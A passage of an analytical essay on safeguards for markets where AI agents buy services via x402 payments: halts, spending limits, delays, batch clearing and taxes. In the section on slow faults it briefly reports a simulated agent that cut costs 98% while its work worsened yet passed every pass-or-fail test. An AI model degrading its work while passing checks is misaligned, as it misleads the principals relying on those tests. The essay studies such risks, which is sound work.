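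Tomašev and colleagues and Reid and colleagues both recommend hiding the exact trigger. Exchanges publish theirs, which lets honest traders plan around the rule and check that the exchange applied it fairly. With a secret rule, a venue could halt a rival's agents and claim they had crossed the threshold. One compromise is to publish the measure and a range, say three to five times the normal rate, and have software draw a new threshold from that range each day. An independent auditor could check the draws afterwards. Anyone running agents would then have to stay below three times the normal rate to be sure of avoiding a halt.

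The magnet effect, in which traders rush to act before a halt, should be weaker for services because buyers have no asset to sell in a hurry. It could still affect products that buyers can store. If agents expect sales of computing time to stop, they may buy more than they need and cause the shortage that trips the breaker.

### Essential services and the power to halt

A payment halt could stop a hospital's agent from buying an urgent translation of a patient's records. The proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety* exempts essential activity from a full pause, but it doesn't say who decides what is essential. Every business would want the exemption, and an exempt agent can be as faulty as any other.

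Exempting a set amount of trade from a halt would be safer than exempting an agent. A hospital that normally buys ten translations an hour could register in advance and keep buying at that rate during a halt. If its agent developed the fault, the loss would be limited to the price of ten translations an hour. The venue or facilitator would have to know the hospital's usual rate, and the exemption would not help a newcomer with a real emergency, who would need to be able to call a person.

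Whoever can halt a market can also use that power to shut out a competitor or a critic. Tomašev and colleagues warn that whoever captures the central infrastructure could disable the safeguards, bypass them or use them as weapons. Attackers could also exploit this infrastructure. According to *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026), a flawed or compromised facilitator can grant access wrongly or misdirect payments across several services, and a button that stops all payments would make it an even more attractive target.

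One answer is that a large facilitator already has this power, since it can refuse payments today without following any published rule. A formal breaker could restrict that power by making halts expire after 15 minutes unless a second, independent party agreed to extend them, and by requiring the facilitator to publish each decision with the measurements behind it. These rules would make abuse easier to detect, but the market would be just as dependent on one company. For x402, that dependence is a strong argument for stopping faults at wallets and venues first.

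### Faults that grow too slowly

A breaker that compares today's trade with last week's misses gradual change. Suppose worthless purchases grow by 5% a day. Each day's total is only about 1.2 times the average of the previous seven days, far below a threshold of four times that average. Yet after 90 days, the daily total is about 80 times what it was at the start.

A breaker that compared current trade with trade on a fixed past date would catch this, but healthy growth would also trip it. Some slow faults don't change the number of deals. Aiersilan and Savitt describe a simulated agent that cut its costs by 98% over 579 interactions while its work got worse. It passed every pass-or-fail test, but continuous measures of quality showed the decline.

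This objection is correct, and it is a reason to add other checks while keeping the breaker. An owner has time to find a slow fault by reading a random sample of purchases every week. The breaker is still needed for the fleet that doubles every minute, because a weekly check would come too late.

### Simpler measures

Limits on spending need no market-wide authority. *Hardening x402* (2026) describes payment software that blocks any x402 payment above a limit per purchase or per day. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* notes that some digital-asset payment systems let developers write both spending limits and limits on the speed of transactions directly into code. The faulty fleet, as 1,000 agents that each normally spend $1.20 a minute, shows how much the choice of limit matters:

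| Limit | Loss before a person acts at ten minutes |
|---|---|
| None | $1.77 million |
| $576 per agent, enough for eight hours of normal work | $576,000 |
| $50 per agent | $50,000 |
| Four times normal spending per minute | $43,600 |
| Halt at four times normal spending | $5,200 |

The $50 budget looks effective, but it would run out after 42 minutes of normal work, so the owner would have to keep refilling it. A daily budget large enough to be convenient still allows a very large loss. A limit on spending per minute prevents most of the loss that a breaker would prevent, without interrupting ordinary work, and any owner can set one today. However, it would not stop thousands of separate owners from together overloading a service.

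Delays before payment can help with a different kind of mistake. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers when it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit during the negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A cooling-off period would give someone a chance to cancel. It would not catch the fleet's 50-cent purchases, and an agent could avoid a delay on large payments by splitting them up. Delaying every one-cent purchase would defeat the purpose of x402.

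Delays can also stop agents from acting at the same moment, but only if the delays differ. If every agent had to wait the same extra minute, their orders would still arrive together, a minute later. In Wang and Saxena's market, the fake headline always caused a crash with 400 agents. When each agent had its own interval between decisions, from one to ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but still did in 97% of runs with 600.

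Batch clearing, the method used in the batch auctions proposed for exchanges, would suit standard products such as computing time, but not translations, because each job is different. It would let the operator see the total demand before any money moves, and hold a batch four times the usual size. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) includes batch clearing as a market rule in its design for simulated economies, but reports no test of whether it makes agents' trade more stable.

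Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction, to discourage agents from flooding others with requests. When Aiersilan and Savitt raised a transaction tax from zero to 30%, welfare fell by nearly half and harm rose slightly. Their scripted agents could not respond by trading less wastefully, so the test gives little evidence of whether a tax would deter agents that can.

Another option is to design the agents themselves to keep the market stable. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) introduces such agents and reports that, in a simulated market, they restored balance in two situations where ordinary agents caused failures. In a real market, each principal would have to choose such an agent, even when a more aggressive one would get a better deal.
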